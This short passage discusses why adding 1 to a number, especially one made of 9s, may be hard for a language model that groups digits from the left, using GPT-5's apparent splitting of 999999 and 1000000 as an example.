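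Neither study measured n+1. Adding 1 should be much easier than adding two long numbers, because there is no second long number to align. Numbers made entirely of 9s are probably the hardest, especially for a model that groups digits from the left, as GPT-5 does. It splits 999999 into 999 and 999, but 1000000 into 100, 000 and 0, so every group changes and the answer has one more group.
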